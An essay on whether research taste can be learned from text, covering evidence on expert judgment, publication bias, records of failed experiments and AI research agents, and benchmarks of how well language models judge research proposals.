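The strongest evidence that experts can judge research in advance comes from NIH grant reviews. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared review scores with later output for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. These differences remained after controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution,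 so the reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs did not show.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20% and found that, within this group, scores did little to separate productive grants from unproductive ones. The two findings are compatible, because a score can predict average output across thousands of grants and still be of little use for choosing between two strong proposals. Funders with little money have to choose between strong proposals, and a researcher with several good ideas and time for one has to make the same kind of choice.

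Neither analysis could include proposals that the NIH never funded, so they can't show how many good ideas the reviewers turned down. If reviewers are better at spotting bad proposals than good ones, as the NeurIPS citations suggest, the analyses also leave out the judgments that reviewers make best.

### When do scientists do their best work?

If strategic taste grows with each project, scientists should choose better problems later in their careers, and their best papers should tend to come late. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues looked for this trend, mainly among 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They measured each paper by its citations after ten years.

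Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other paper they published. Scientists tend to publish their most cited paper fairly early in their careers, but only because they publish more papers in those years. When Sinatra and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers, the timing of the most cited papers looked much the same.

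They explained the pattern with a simple model:

citations of a paper after ten years = Q × p

Here p is the luck of each paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is specific to each scientist. Q differs widely between scientists but stays roughly constant over a career. Some scientists therefore do consistently better work than others, but scientists don't seem to get better with practice.

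The sample was large enough to reveal a moderate improvement. If each paper in the second half of a career were 20% more likely to be the scientist's best than each paper in the first half, the best paper would fall in the second half in 54.5% of careers (1.2 divided by 2.2) instead of 50%. With 2,887 careers, chance would rarely move the figure by more than two percentage points.

Taste could still improve with age while a decline in something else hides the improvement. Citations also reflect execution, effort and fashion, and an older scientist may choose better problems but have less time for the laboratory, or keep working on a subject that others have left. Senior scientists also put their names on papers whose topics their students chose. The constant Q could include taste, if scientists acquire most of it before they publish much. That would fit the idea that students pick up taste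 from their supervisors better than the idea that taste builds up over decades.

### Do mentors recognise taste in newcomers?

If differences in taste appear early, experienced researchers might spot them in applicants. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an attempt to measure this in the summer 2026 intake of an AI safety fellowship, which places about 120 people with about 100 mentors. Applicants for many of the projects took a test evaluating a hypothetical research direction. The analysts checked whether each of the 393 test-takers was on a mentor's ranked list of candidates.

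In pairs of one applicant whom mentors ranked and one whom they didn't, the ranked applicant scored higher on the taste test 63% of the time (95% range 57% to 69%). An overall score for skills and experience did about equally well, at 62%. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so the taste test seems to have measured something that the rest of the application didn't. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top band, compared with 12% of those in the bottom band.

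This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test was optional, and stronger applicants were more likely to take it. Mentors also seem to have seen the results, since MATS notes that they disregarded high scores from applicants flagged for cheating with AI. If mentors used the scores to draw up their lists, the test predicted their choices partly because it influenced them. The analysis also compared scores with mentors' opinions from before the fellowship, so it can't show whether high scorers went on to do better research.

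### How much skill could the noise hide?

Researchers clearly have some ability to judge ideas. The reviewers in Li and Agha's study predicted later output, and the average expert forecast was close to the truth. But each person's judgment is noisy, and there is little evidence that more experience improves it much. This is still consistent with a weaker version of the experience view, in which years of research give people a small advantage that could be invisible in one person's career but detectable across 130,000 grants.

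Averaging judgments helps because different judges make different errors, which partly cancel out. So a community's knowledge from experience can be much better than any one member's. This is a reason for someone learning taste to study many people's judgments instead of relying on one mentor's or their own.

Noise also limits what a test can show when expert opinion is the standard. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) puts the typical correlation between two grant reviewers at 0.2 to 0.4, and argues that this caps how closely any outside judge can match them. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of ρ between two judges means that they put a random pair of proposals in the same order with probability

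½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

If two reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.3, in the middle of that range, the reviewers would agree on about 60% of pairs. An ideal judge, who always knew which proposal a very large panel would prefer, would agree with a single reviewer more often, because only the reviewer's judgment would be noisy. Their correlation would be √0.3, or about 0.55, which means agreement on about 68% of pairs. Although 68% looks mediocre, it would be the highest score a model could achieve on such a test.

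Test builders can raise this ceiling by averaging more experts, although averaging can't correct an error that all the experts share. With 12 reviewers per proposal, the ideal judge would match their average on about 87% of pairs. The ceiling also depends on the experts and the proposals. AI safety researchers seem less noisy than typical grant reviewers, with an estimated 77% agreement in the test by Baig and colleagues.

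## What does the literature record, and what does it leave out?

A newcomer who wants to learn from more than one mentor's judgment can find many other researchers' judgments in print. Authors explain in their introductions why they thought a problem was worth solving. Referees object that the question is trivial or that the method can't answer it, and the authors reply. Other researchers write surveys that rank a field's open directions, or look back on their own choices in memoirs, interviews and forum posts. Later papers show which of these choices succeeded.

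Suppose the doctoral student with the odd measurement finds a fifteen-year-old paper about a similar anomaly. She can learn from the introduction why its authors pursued the anomaly, from the reviews (if the journal published them) what sceptics thought, and from later papers who was right. A project of her own would also give her a prediction, some reasons and a result, but it would take a year or more instead of an afternoon. She can also practise by reading the opening pages of old papers and guessing what became of the work before she looks it up. At five guesses a day, she would need less than six weeks to make the 194 comparisons that would take 97 years at two projects a year.

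A language model can read far more papers than a person can. Someone who read a paper every day for 40 years would get through less than 1% of the papers that Tong and colleagues drew on.

Some researchers think the current literature teaches judgment badly but still expect models to learn it from text. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the text used to train language models omits too much of what scientists know. But they think a model with scientific judgment must start from "public data of it being exercised", such as open peer review. They expect reviews of research proposals to be even more useful, because those reviewers judge ideas without seeing results. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Last Human-Written Paper* that whenever a researcher rejects, revises or endorses something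 during a project, she leaves "a preference signal over what constitutes good research".

Funders keep most proposals and reviews confidential, and few researchers publish a log of their decisions, so readers usually see only the finished paper.

### The tidied story

In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that it is, because the standard format gives a false picture of how scientists think. He was not accusing them of inventing facts. Authors present their results as if they had gathered them with no expectations, and wait until the discussion to ask what the results mean. Medawar argued that scientists actually start with a hypothesis, which determines which observations they treat as relevant and why "some experiments are done rather than others".

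A reader trying to acquire taste needs to know what the scientist expected to find. Medawar wanted authors to put the discussion first. That would help, but an author who writes the introduction after seeing the results can still describe a hypothesis she didn't have at the start. Medawar also doubted that anyone could explain where hypotheses come from, because he thought they arise by guesswork or inspiration, not by a logical method. Readers of an honest paper in his format would therefore learn what the scientist expected, but not how she came to expect it.

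Papers also leave out the order in which researchers tried things. *XScientist* (2026), which describes a system for logging the work of AI research agents, points out that someone who sees only the final successful experiment can't tell whether the researchers changed their measure of success halfway through or quietly dropped a failed comparison. Readers also can't tell whether the successful experiment was the researchers' first idea, which would be some evidence of good taste, or their fortieth, which may only show persistence.

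Liu and colleagues measured how little a conventional write-up records about dead ends and rejected alternatives. They gave a language model 35 questions about these in seven machine learning tasks. The model scored 16% when given a paper-style account of the solution and its code, and 81% when given a structured record that included earlier failed attempts. The gap is unsurprising because the write-ups contained almost none of the answers, and a person who learns from papers lacks the same information.

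Papers also leave out private reasons for choosing a problem. A group may choose one because it already owns the equipment, because a rival has just left the field or because a student needs a quick publication. The introduction will give a scientific justification instead. A reader who copies the choice without the equipment or the lucky timing may be much less likely to succeed.

### Results that nobody writes up

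Usually no one knows how many studies go unpublished, because there is no list of all the studies researchers have run. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) used a complete archive of experiments kept by TESS, a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments for social scientists whose proposals pass peer review. Franco and colleagues traced what had happened to 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, and emailed the researchers whose experiments seemed to have disappeared.

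They called a result strong if it supported all or most of the authors' hypotheses, and null if it supported few or none.

| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% |

Poor design is unlikely to explain the difference, because reviewers had approved every experiment and TESS required samples large enough to detect an effect. Rejection by journals doesn't seem to explain it either. Of the experiments that authors wrote up, 59% of those with null results were published, compared with 64% of those with strong results, a gap that was not statistically significant.

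Most of the filtering happened before any editor saw the work. Of 26 authors who explained why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Two others later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. Readers of those papers would see support for hypotheses that the better experiments had not supported.

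The problem has since shrunk, at least in this programme. *Knowledge Production Processes* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2023) surveyed people who applied to TESS between 2012 and 2018. Researchers were still less likely to write up null results, but the gap was much smaller than a decade earlier. Elsewhere, null results remain rare in print. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract findings from about 100,000 political science articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Articles may report other null results after the abstract, so this figure probably makes the shortage look worse than it is. Still, 22% of the TESS experiments that Franco and colleagues studied had null results, as did 9% of the published ones.

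The literature records even less about ideas that nobody tries. Moniz and colleagues also asked what happened to 437 proposals that TESS turned down. The applicants had already designed these studies in detail, but they abandoned 113 of them, or 26%. Applicants with more time for research were more likely to carry on, so quality alone didn't decide which studies went ahead. Readers can't learn from the literature whether the abandoned ideas were good, and the applicants wouldn't have learned it from experience either, because they never saw a result.

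### The missing denominator

Unpublished failures make it hard to learn how likely an approach is to work. Suppose researchers have two approaches to the same problem. Approach A succeeds 30% of the time, and they try it 250 times. Approach B succeeds only 10% of the time, but it is more fashionable, and they try it 750 times:

A: 250 × 0.30 = 75 successes

B: 750 × 0.10 = 75 successes

Suppose researchers try approach A 250 times and succeed 30% of the time, and try approach B 750 times and succeed 10% of the time. If only successes are published, a reader finds 75 papers on each approach and can't tell that A is three times as likely to work. To work out the success rates, she needs to know how many attempts were made. If researchers had tried B 1,500 times, she would find 150 papers on it and might well conclude that B was the better choice.

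Even an incomplete record of failures would help a reader a great deal. In the TESS data, authors published roughly 60% of their successes and 20% of their failures.

| | Attempts | Published successes | Published failures | Apparent success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach A | 250 | 45 | 35 | 56% | 30% |
| Approach B | 750 | 45 | 135 | 25% | 10% |

The reader would now be too optimistic about both approaches, but she would rank them correctly. Selective publication triples the ratio of successes to failures for both A and B, so it doesn't change their order. B would look better than A only if researchers published a much smaller share of B's failures, less than about 5% compared with 20% for A. That could happen if most of the groups working on B were companies that kept their failures secret.

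The better choice also depends on how valuable a success would be. If a success with B were four times as valuable as one with A, B would be the better choice despite its lower success rate (0.10 × 4 is more than 0.30 × 1). Papers give readers a fair idea of how valuable a success is, but not of how often the approach fails. Someone who learns only from papers may therefore recognise valuable problems but badly misjudge which ones she can solve.

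The number of attempts behind a published result can be large. Alexander Norquist, a chemist at Haverford College in the United States, told the college that a paper of his describing five reactions might have a hundred attempts behind it. According to Lab Manager's *Intuition and Failure Are Valuable Ingredients in Chemistry*, each new metal-organic framework, a type of porous crystal, comes after 10 to 100 failed attempts. That is a success rate of 1% to 9%, and a chemist deciding whether to start such a project would want to know where in that range it falls.

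Because the literature leaves out how many attempts were made, people with experience have an advantage even if taste isn't tacit at all. Members of Norquist's laboratory know roughly how often experiments fail because they were there, but they could write that number down.

### Learning from failed reactions

Norquist's laboratory had recorded its failures in notebooks. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues, a Haverford team that included Norquist, used these notebooks to train a machine learning model to predict whether a reaction would work from the properties of its ingredients. They collected about 4,000 reactions, including many unpublished failures that they called "dark reactions". They then tested the model on 34 organic building blocks that were not in the notebooks. ChemistryViews reported that 89% of the reactions the model recommended succeeded, compared with 78% of those chosen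 by experienced chemists.

The model did better than people with years of experience running reactions, even though it had none. But it was trained on both successes and failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

Bisht and colleagues describe an experiment in which Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) took data from systematic experiments and gave it the same surplus of successes as the published literature. The correlation between a model's predictions and the real outcomes fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Models trained on published reactions also stayed below 0.5, even with up to 190,000 examples, whereas adding a few thousand more varied examples cut the errors substantially. More papers of the usual kind would not have made up for the missing failures.

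Failures seem to help most when successes are scarce. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model trained on US patents to predict reaction products. They then tried to improve it on one family of reactions, using 22 successful reactions and 748 failed ones. Fine-tuning on the successes alone left it at 54.9% accuracy, no better than before. Reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained to tell successes from failures, raised accuracy to 58.6%. With 220 successes, fine-tuning did better, reaching 68.5% against 63.2% for reinforcement learning.

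The failures in that test were artificial. On a second dataset, from real experiments, reinforcement learning did better by only one to three percentage points, whether successes were scarce or plentiful. The two methods also differ in ways other than their use of failures, so some of the gain may come from the training method itself.

Chemists can also avoid the gap in the literature by running thousands of reactions and keeping every result. A 2025 workshop paper, *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction*, describes models trained on up to 100,000 such reactions. In a test on one common type of reaction, 87% of the models' picks worked, compared with about 61% of those made by PhD-level chemists. Where nobody kept the failures, statistical methods can partly replace them. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled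 Learning* (2026) presents a method that adds artificial failures to a dataset dominated by successes; the method significantly improved predictions.

All these studies concern tactical taste, since the chemists had already decided what kind of compound to make. They could compare thousands of attempts because the attempts differed in a few measurable ways, such as ingredients and temperature. Abandoned research projects are much less alike. Even with a complete list, the doctoral student would have to use her judgment to decide which projects resembled hers before she could estimate her chances.

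### When AI agents keep the notebook

Scientists have long known that failures are worth recording, but few record them. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier remedies, such as journals for negative results, failed because they demanded extra work without reward. AI agents' failures are easier to record because their instructions, code and results already exist as text. Liu and colleagues examined 24,008 attempts by AI agents at a set of machine learning research tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90% of the money spent. Without a record of those runs, the next agent may spend money repeating the same mistakes.

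To test whether such a record helps, Liu and colleagues gave two agents the same five tasks, with up to eight hours and $50 for each attempt. Both agents had the standard solution and its code and had to improve on it. One also had a record of earlier agents' attempts, from which the researchers had removed every attempt that beat the standard solution.

The agent with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. On one, it adopted a good idea after 9 minutes, while the other agent took 395 minutes to reach the same idea. On another, the agent without the record tried a known dead end, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later, apparently having forgotten the first attempt.

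But the agent with the record finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the two it lost, it stuck to a design recommended in the record, while the other agent won by compressing the input data, an idea that was not in the record. When Liu and colleagues repeated the two lost tasks with an older, weaker model, the agent with the record won both. Five tasks are too few to settle much, but it makes sense that a list of past attempts would most help someone who has no better ideas and could hold back someone who does.

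The experiment also shows why a recorded failure can be hard to interpret. An approach may fail because it is bad or because the person or model trying it wasn't good enough. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each failure with the type of model that produced it, so that it is clear when a stronger model should try again. A supervisor does something similar when she tells a student that an idea failed ten years ago only because computers were too slow.

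Several groups want to make complete records routine. *Symposium* (2026) describes a shared archive in which AI agents publish everything they do, including negative results and dead ends, to preserve what it calls the "lore of the laboratory". Bisht and colleagues want AI systems to register every hypothesis before testing it, so that from then on the record would show how many were tried, a number now missing. Ding (2026) adds in *Scaling Science* that nobody should discard a record just because current models can't use it, since an unexplained anomaly may make sense only alongside later results.

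### What better records could not supply

Better records could fill most of the gaps described so far. Researchers know which experiments failed, in what order they tried them and why they dropped a project. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational, meaning that it goes unwritten only because of secrecy, habit or lack of time. Researchers may not want to publish all their reasons, but a funder could at least require them to report what became of each project. Publishing reviews of proposals would also show what experts thought of a project before its results were known.

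The literature cannot show how an untried idea would have turned out. If researchers avoid a kind of problem because they believe it is hopeless, the literature will contain no successes on it, and a learner will pick up the belief without any evidence for it. To test the belief, somebody has to run the experiment, though others can then learn from the result.

A learner with excellent records might still lack something, depending on what "tacit" means. In the weak sense, researchers can't explain their judgments, but a learner could find the pattern in them from enough recorded choices. In the strong sense, the judgments depend on things that are never recorded. Bisht and colleagues give the example of an experienced researcher who recognises that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, but can't fully explain how she knows. They suggest filming laboratory work and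 having experts annotate the videos. The annotated videos would capture more of what she saw, but not everything she was remembering from earlier experiments.

Fields differ in how much goes unrecorded. A chemist notices colours, smells and the behaviour of a particular instrument, but never writes most of this down. In machine learning, nearly everything happens on a computer, so a log can preserve almost all the evidence the researcher had. If a learner studied thousands of such logs and still chose worse experiments than someone who had run experiments herself, missing evidence would be a poor explanation for the difference, and the case for direct experience would be much stronger.

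## Can general-purpose models tell good proposals from bad?

A language model is trained on far more of the literature than any researcher has read, but it has no experience of spending a year on a project that failed. If published text teaches taste, a model with no special training in judging research should already have some. Tests of such models can't settle the question cleanly, because companies train their models with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining before releasing them. A good score may come partly from practice on coding and research tasks, and a bad one may come from training to be agreeable. Base models, which have had only pretraining, come closest to isolating what a model learns from text, and two of the tests include some.

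### Predicting results in neuroscience

The most encouraging early evidence came from BrainBench, a test that Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took recent abstracts from the Journal of Neuroscience and made a second version of each, with the same background and methods but a different, plausible result. Neuroscientists had to pick the real one. Each model's pick was the version to which it assigned the higher probability.

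The models were right 81% of the time on average, and the 171 neuroscientists were right 63% of the time. Even the people who knew the topic best were right only 66% of the time. The models' ability seems to have come from reading, because base models did better than versions trained for conversation, and further training on neuroscience papers raised one model's accuracy by about three percentage points.

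Predicting results is useful for research taste, since an experiment with an obvious outcome is rarely worth running. But in BrainBench, researchers had already chosen the experiments. A model could predict how studies of a certain kind usually turn out without being able to identify which are worth doing. All the abstracts had also passed peer review, so a model could score higher by learning what sort of result gets published.

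### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

Baig and colleagues directly tested how well ideas can be judged, using proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows at Anthropic. They had the model Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted these proposals, and wrote more questions themselves. The model then drafted 80 new proposals for each of 45 questions and narrowed them to three per question, for a total of 135.

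Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read each proposal independently, spending about six minutes on it. They then met in pairs to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores.

To keep the clearest preferences, Baig and colleagues used a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. They also allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Of these, 18 compared two answers to the same question and 74 compared answers to different questions.

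To estimate how an expert would do on this test, Baig and colleagues compared the answers with the scores of the two researchers who had read the same proposals but discussed them separately. The scores matched the answers 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

Baig and colleagues then tested 19 models. They showed each model every pair in both orders, with and without the original questions, and averaged its answers. The table shows six of the models.

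| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question, shown (18 pairs) | Same question, hidden (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% | 76% | 82% | not tested |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | 69% | 31% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 59% | 66% | 33% | 53% |
| Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 56% | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 51% | 52% | 22% | 39% |
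| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 48% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 41% | 47% | 22% | 56% |

The figures for different questions come from models that could see the questions. When the questions were hidden, Fable 5's score for different questions fell from 69% to 61%.

The overall scores look much like guessing. On 92 pairs, someone guessing at random would typically score about five percentage points above or below 50%. The 19 models averaged 52%, and their scores varied by about the same amount. The best of 19 random guessers would be expected to score about 60%, which is what the top model, Fable 5, scored. General ability didn't help much either, since Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, did better than the far stronger Opus 5.

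Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions is harder to attribute to chance. Guessing would score that high on 74 pairs only about once in a thousand tries, so even the best of 19 guessers would rarely reach it. But the pairs are not independent, because four proposals appear ten times each, and a judge's opinion of those four partly determines the result on 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those 40 pairs, Haiku 4.5 fell to 40%, Fable 5 scored 62%, and the researchers' figure fell to about 70%. With only 52 pairs left, the eight-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could easily be chance.

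Fable 5 also improved when it could reason longer before answering, from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest. It gained the same 12 points when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

Nine of the 19 models came out after Fable 5, and all nine scored lower than it did, four of them under 50%. A score slightly under 50% is consistent with guessing. Only a score below about 40% would suggest that a model had detected a difference between the proposals but interpreted it backwards.

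### Biases and shortcuts

Many of the models' mistakes were systematic. Some models' estimates of which of two proposals was better shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the order was swapped. Models more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

Models did worst when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. Researchers and models were instructed to judge the quality of an idea, not how well it answered the question, but the models often ignored this. For these pairs, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on how well each proposal answered the question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models on these 18 pairs from 29% to 47%. That removed the bias, but the models still did no better than chance on pairs where researchers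 agreed 82% of the time.

Baig and colleagues tried to teach models the researchers' taste by showing them the researchers' scores and comments on 30 questions, then tested the models on other questions. With these examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the highest of any model in this comparison, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%.

The justifications suggest that the models were learning shortcuts. The models often identified which techniques a researcher liked and looked for those in the new proposals. One model's justification was that a researcher gave mostly 3s and marked down ideas that relied heavily on artificial data. A student who learned only this from her supervisor would know what he disliked but not why, and would not know how to judge a good project that needed artificial data.

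### What does the experts' 77% mean?

The most serious objection to the test is that the experts barely agreed with one another. Before discussion, researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% only for preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident, and to about 80% when the scores also differed by two points. It stayed near 50% when researchers were less confident. The 77% therefore applies to easy cases. If the student asked a safety researcher to choose between two reasonable proposals, a second researcher might well choose the other one.

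The agreement that did emerge is probably not just conformity, because Baig and colleagues compared each researcher only with people from the other discussion pair. Averaging the scores that two researchers gave before they talked didn't increase agreement, so the conversation seems to have added information. Some of that information was mundane, since in 17% of the 129 disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new settings, and in 21% they weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

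Critics have also pointed out that the researchers discussed their judgments while the models worked alone. In an online exchange, one of the test's builders agreed that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. But he argued that the natural way to give a model more time is to let it reason for longer, and that a capable model should use this time better than it would by imitating a two-person discussion. Fable 5's improvement fits this argument, though nobody has ruled out that a debate between several models would do better still.

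The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web for related work. A real decision about a four-month project would take longer, and both the researchers and the models might do better with more time.

Baig and colleagues also scored the models against researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the 50 proposals in the final test, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might have been right. Baig and colleagues argue that safety research often concerns future AI systems and has no measurable outcome yet, which leaves human judgment as the only available standard, so they looked for cases in which people agree. Agreement is a reasonable standard for a model meant to stand in for a colleague's feedback, but it doesn't show whether that feedback is right.

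Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers. None of the ten had more than four years of experience in the field, which is early training if taste takes decades to develop. The test therefore compares models with fairly junior specialists.

### Can models spot a flawed design?

Judging whether an experiment can answer its question is a narrower task than judging whether the question is worth asking, and reviewers agree on it more easily. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the narrower judgment in *SoundnessBench*, using submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. From 35,209 papers submitted for the 2022 to 2026 conferences, they kept those whose reviewers were confident and gave similar soundness scores, then dropped those with middling scores. This left 641 sound papers and 458 unsound ones. A model turned each paper into a proposal containing the hypothesis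 and planned experiments but no results.

Twelve models then had to call each proposal sound or unsound. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average. Ho and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, which told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. With this prompt, the models approved only 20% of the unsound proposals, but they also rejected most of the sound ones.

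| Model | Ordinary prompt: unsound rejected | Ordinary prompt: sound approved | Average | Strict prompt: unsound rejected | Strict prompt: sound approved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 models | 26% | 92% | 59% | 80% | 36% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 75% | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28% | 97% | 63% | 72% | 66% | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20% | 98% | 59% | 76% | 60% | 68% |

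The averages can be compared directly with pairwise accuracy. If a model judges one sound proposal and one unsound one, picks the one it approves, and chooses at random when both get the same verdict, its chance of picking the sound one equals the average of the two percentages. By this measure, the strict prompt did not make the typical model better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It did help Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which had evidently detected differences between proposals even when they approved both.

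The reviewers had read complete papers, so poor results may have influenced their view of the design. To check this, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models approved 65% of the proposals labeled unsound in this group, whether the labels came from the reviewers or the 12 researchers.

By a rough calculation from the published percentages, the experts, who saw only the proposals, rejected about 92% of those the reviewers had found unsound and approved about 58% of those the reviewers had found sound, an average of 75%. With the ordinary prompt, the models averaged 59% on the same proposals, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 69%. Ho and colleagues caution that their expert judgments don't establish the best that people could do.

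They also tested several explanations for why the models overrated proposals. The base and conversational versions of one Qwen model behaved similarly, so training to please users is probably not the main cause. Results were also similar for papers from 2026, which some of the models could not have seen in training. A system that looked up related papers before judging still approved about two-thirds of the unsound proposals, even with a high threshold.

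GPT-5.4 could recognise obvious errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It had more trouble with the subtler weaknesses in real papers.

### Predicting which papers others will cite

Expert opinion may be a poor standard if experts are often wrong. *TastyBench* used citations instead. Mahajan and his co-authors took 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, and counted how many citations each gained per month over its first 15 months. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and Elo rating, a method from chess, turned the wins and losses into a ranking of the papers.

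Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at telling good proposals from bad, and no better than some weaker models. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project to pursue, which would gather citations faster, or which had actually done so. Longer descriptions of the methods didn't help much. With the full introduction and methods sections, the correlation between Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking and the actual ranking rose to 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results.

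This test was hard because the papers all came from one narrow area and had at least 20 citations, which excluded the failures that are easiest to recognise. It also used only 38 papers, so chance alone could produce a correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. A set as large as the one Tong and colleagues built from citation records could detect much weaker ability.

### Models as judges of novelty

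If models judge ideas badly, it matters most when one model decides which of another model's ideas go forward. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, examined this using research questions, which are easier to compare than full proposals. They reconstructed 1,434 questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They then gave models the earlier work those papers built on and asked each for five questions of its own.

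Two models judged how non-obvious each question was. When they scored the questions separately, both preferred the best of GPT-5.5's five questions to the human one in 27% of cases, and most of the rest were ties. When they saw all the questions together, both preferred GPT-5.5's best question in 49% of cases.

Two human experts made the same kind of comparison on 50 cases and reached the opposite verdict.

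| Judge | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The model judges' percentages exaggerate their preference, because GPT-5.5 had five chances to beat a single human question. A judge that scored the six questions at random, with no ties, would rank one of GPT-5.5's first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% therefore doesn't show that it thought GPT-5.5's questions were generally better. Still, Gemini showed little preference for the human questions, while both experts preferred them in most cases.

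The experts didn't agree much with each other either. They gave the same verdict in 60% of cases, but they would have agreed in about half by chance, because both usually favoured the human question.

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and stayed too close to the papers it had read. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judge models to rate narrowness directly, the results came closer to the experts' view. Gemini scored the questions from 0 to 3, with higher scores for questions more closely tied to a single source. The human questions averaged 0.47, while GPT-5.5's averaged 1.35, even counting only the broadest question in each set of five. Gemini could evidently detect narrowness but had not counted it when judging novelty.

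### Missing knowledge, unused knowledge or noisy labels?

Noisy labels must account for some of the poor scores, because no judge can reliably match opinions that the experts might reverse after a ten-minute conversation. But noise pushes scores towards 50%, so it can't explain consistent biases such as leading models scoring 29% on answers to the same question, or a dozen models approving three-quarters of the unsound designs. Human judges also did better than the models against the same imperfect labels, though removing the four most frequent proposals shrinks their lead in the safety test.

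There is good evidence that models hold relevant information that they don't use when choosing between proposals. Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible and more novel. The models' overall choices correlated strongly with their ratings of importance (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' preferences (0.07 to 0.23). Their ratings of novelty had almost no correlation with their overall choices, but correlated more strongly with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51).

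If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, correlations of that size mean that always picking the proposal a model rated more novel would match the researchers on about 65% to 72% of pairs. That is better than any of the models did when asked for an overall verdict in the standard test. But this rule comes from looking at the answers, so it would need testing on new proposals before anyone relied on it.

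The prompt can also change a model's score considerably. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring instructions and 60% with them. Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's opinion and 62% when asked for its own. The test is small, so some of these differences will be due to chance, but they make it risky to conclude from one prompt that a model lacks taste.

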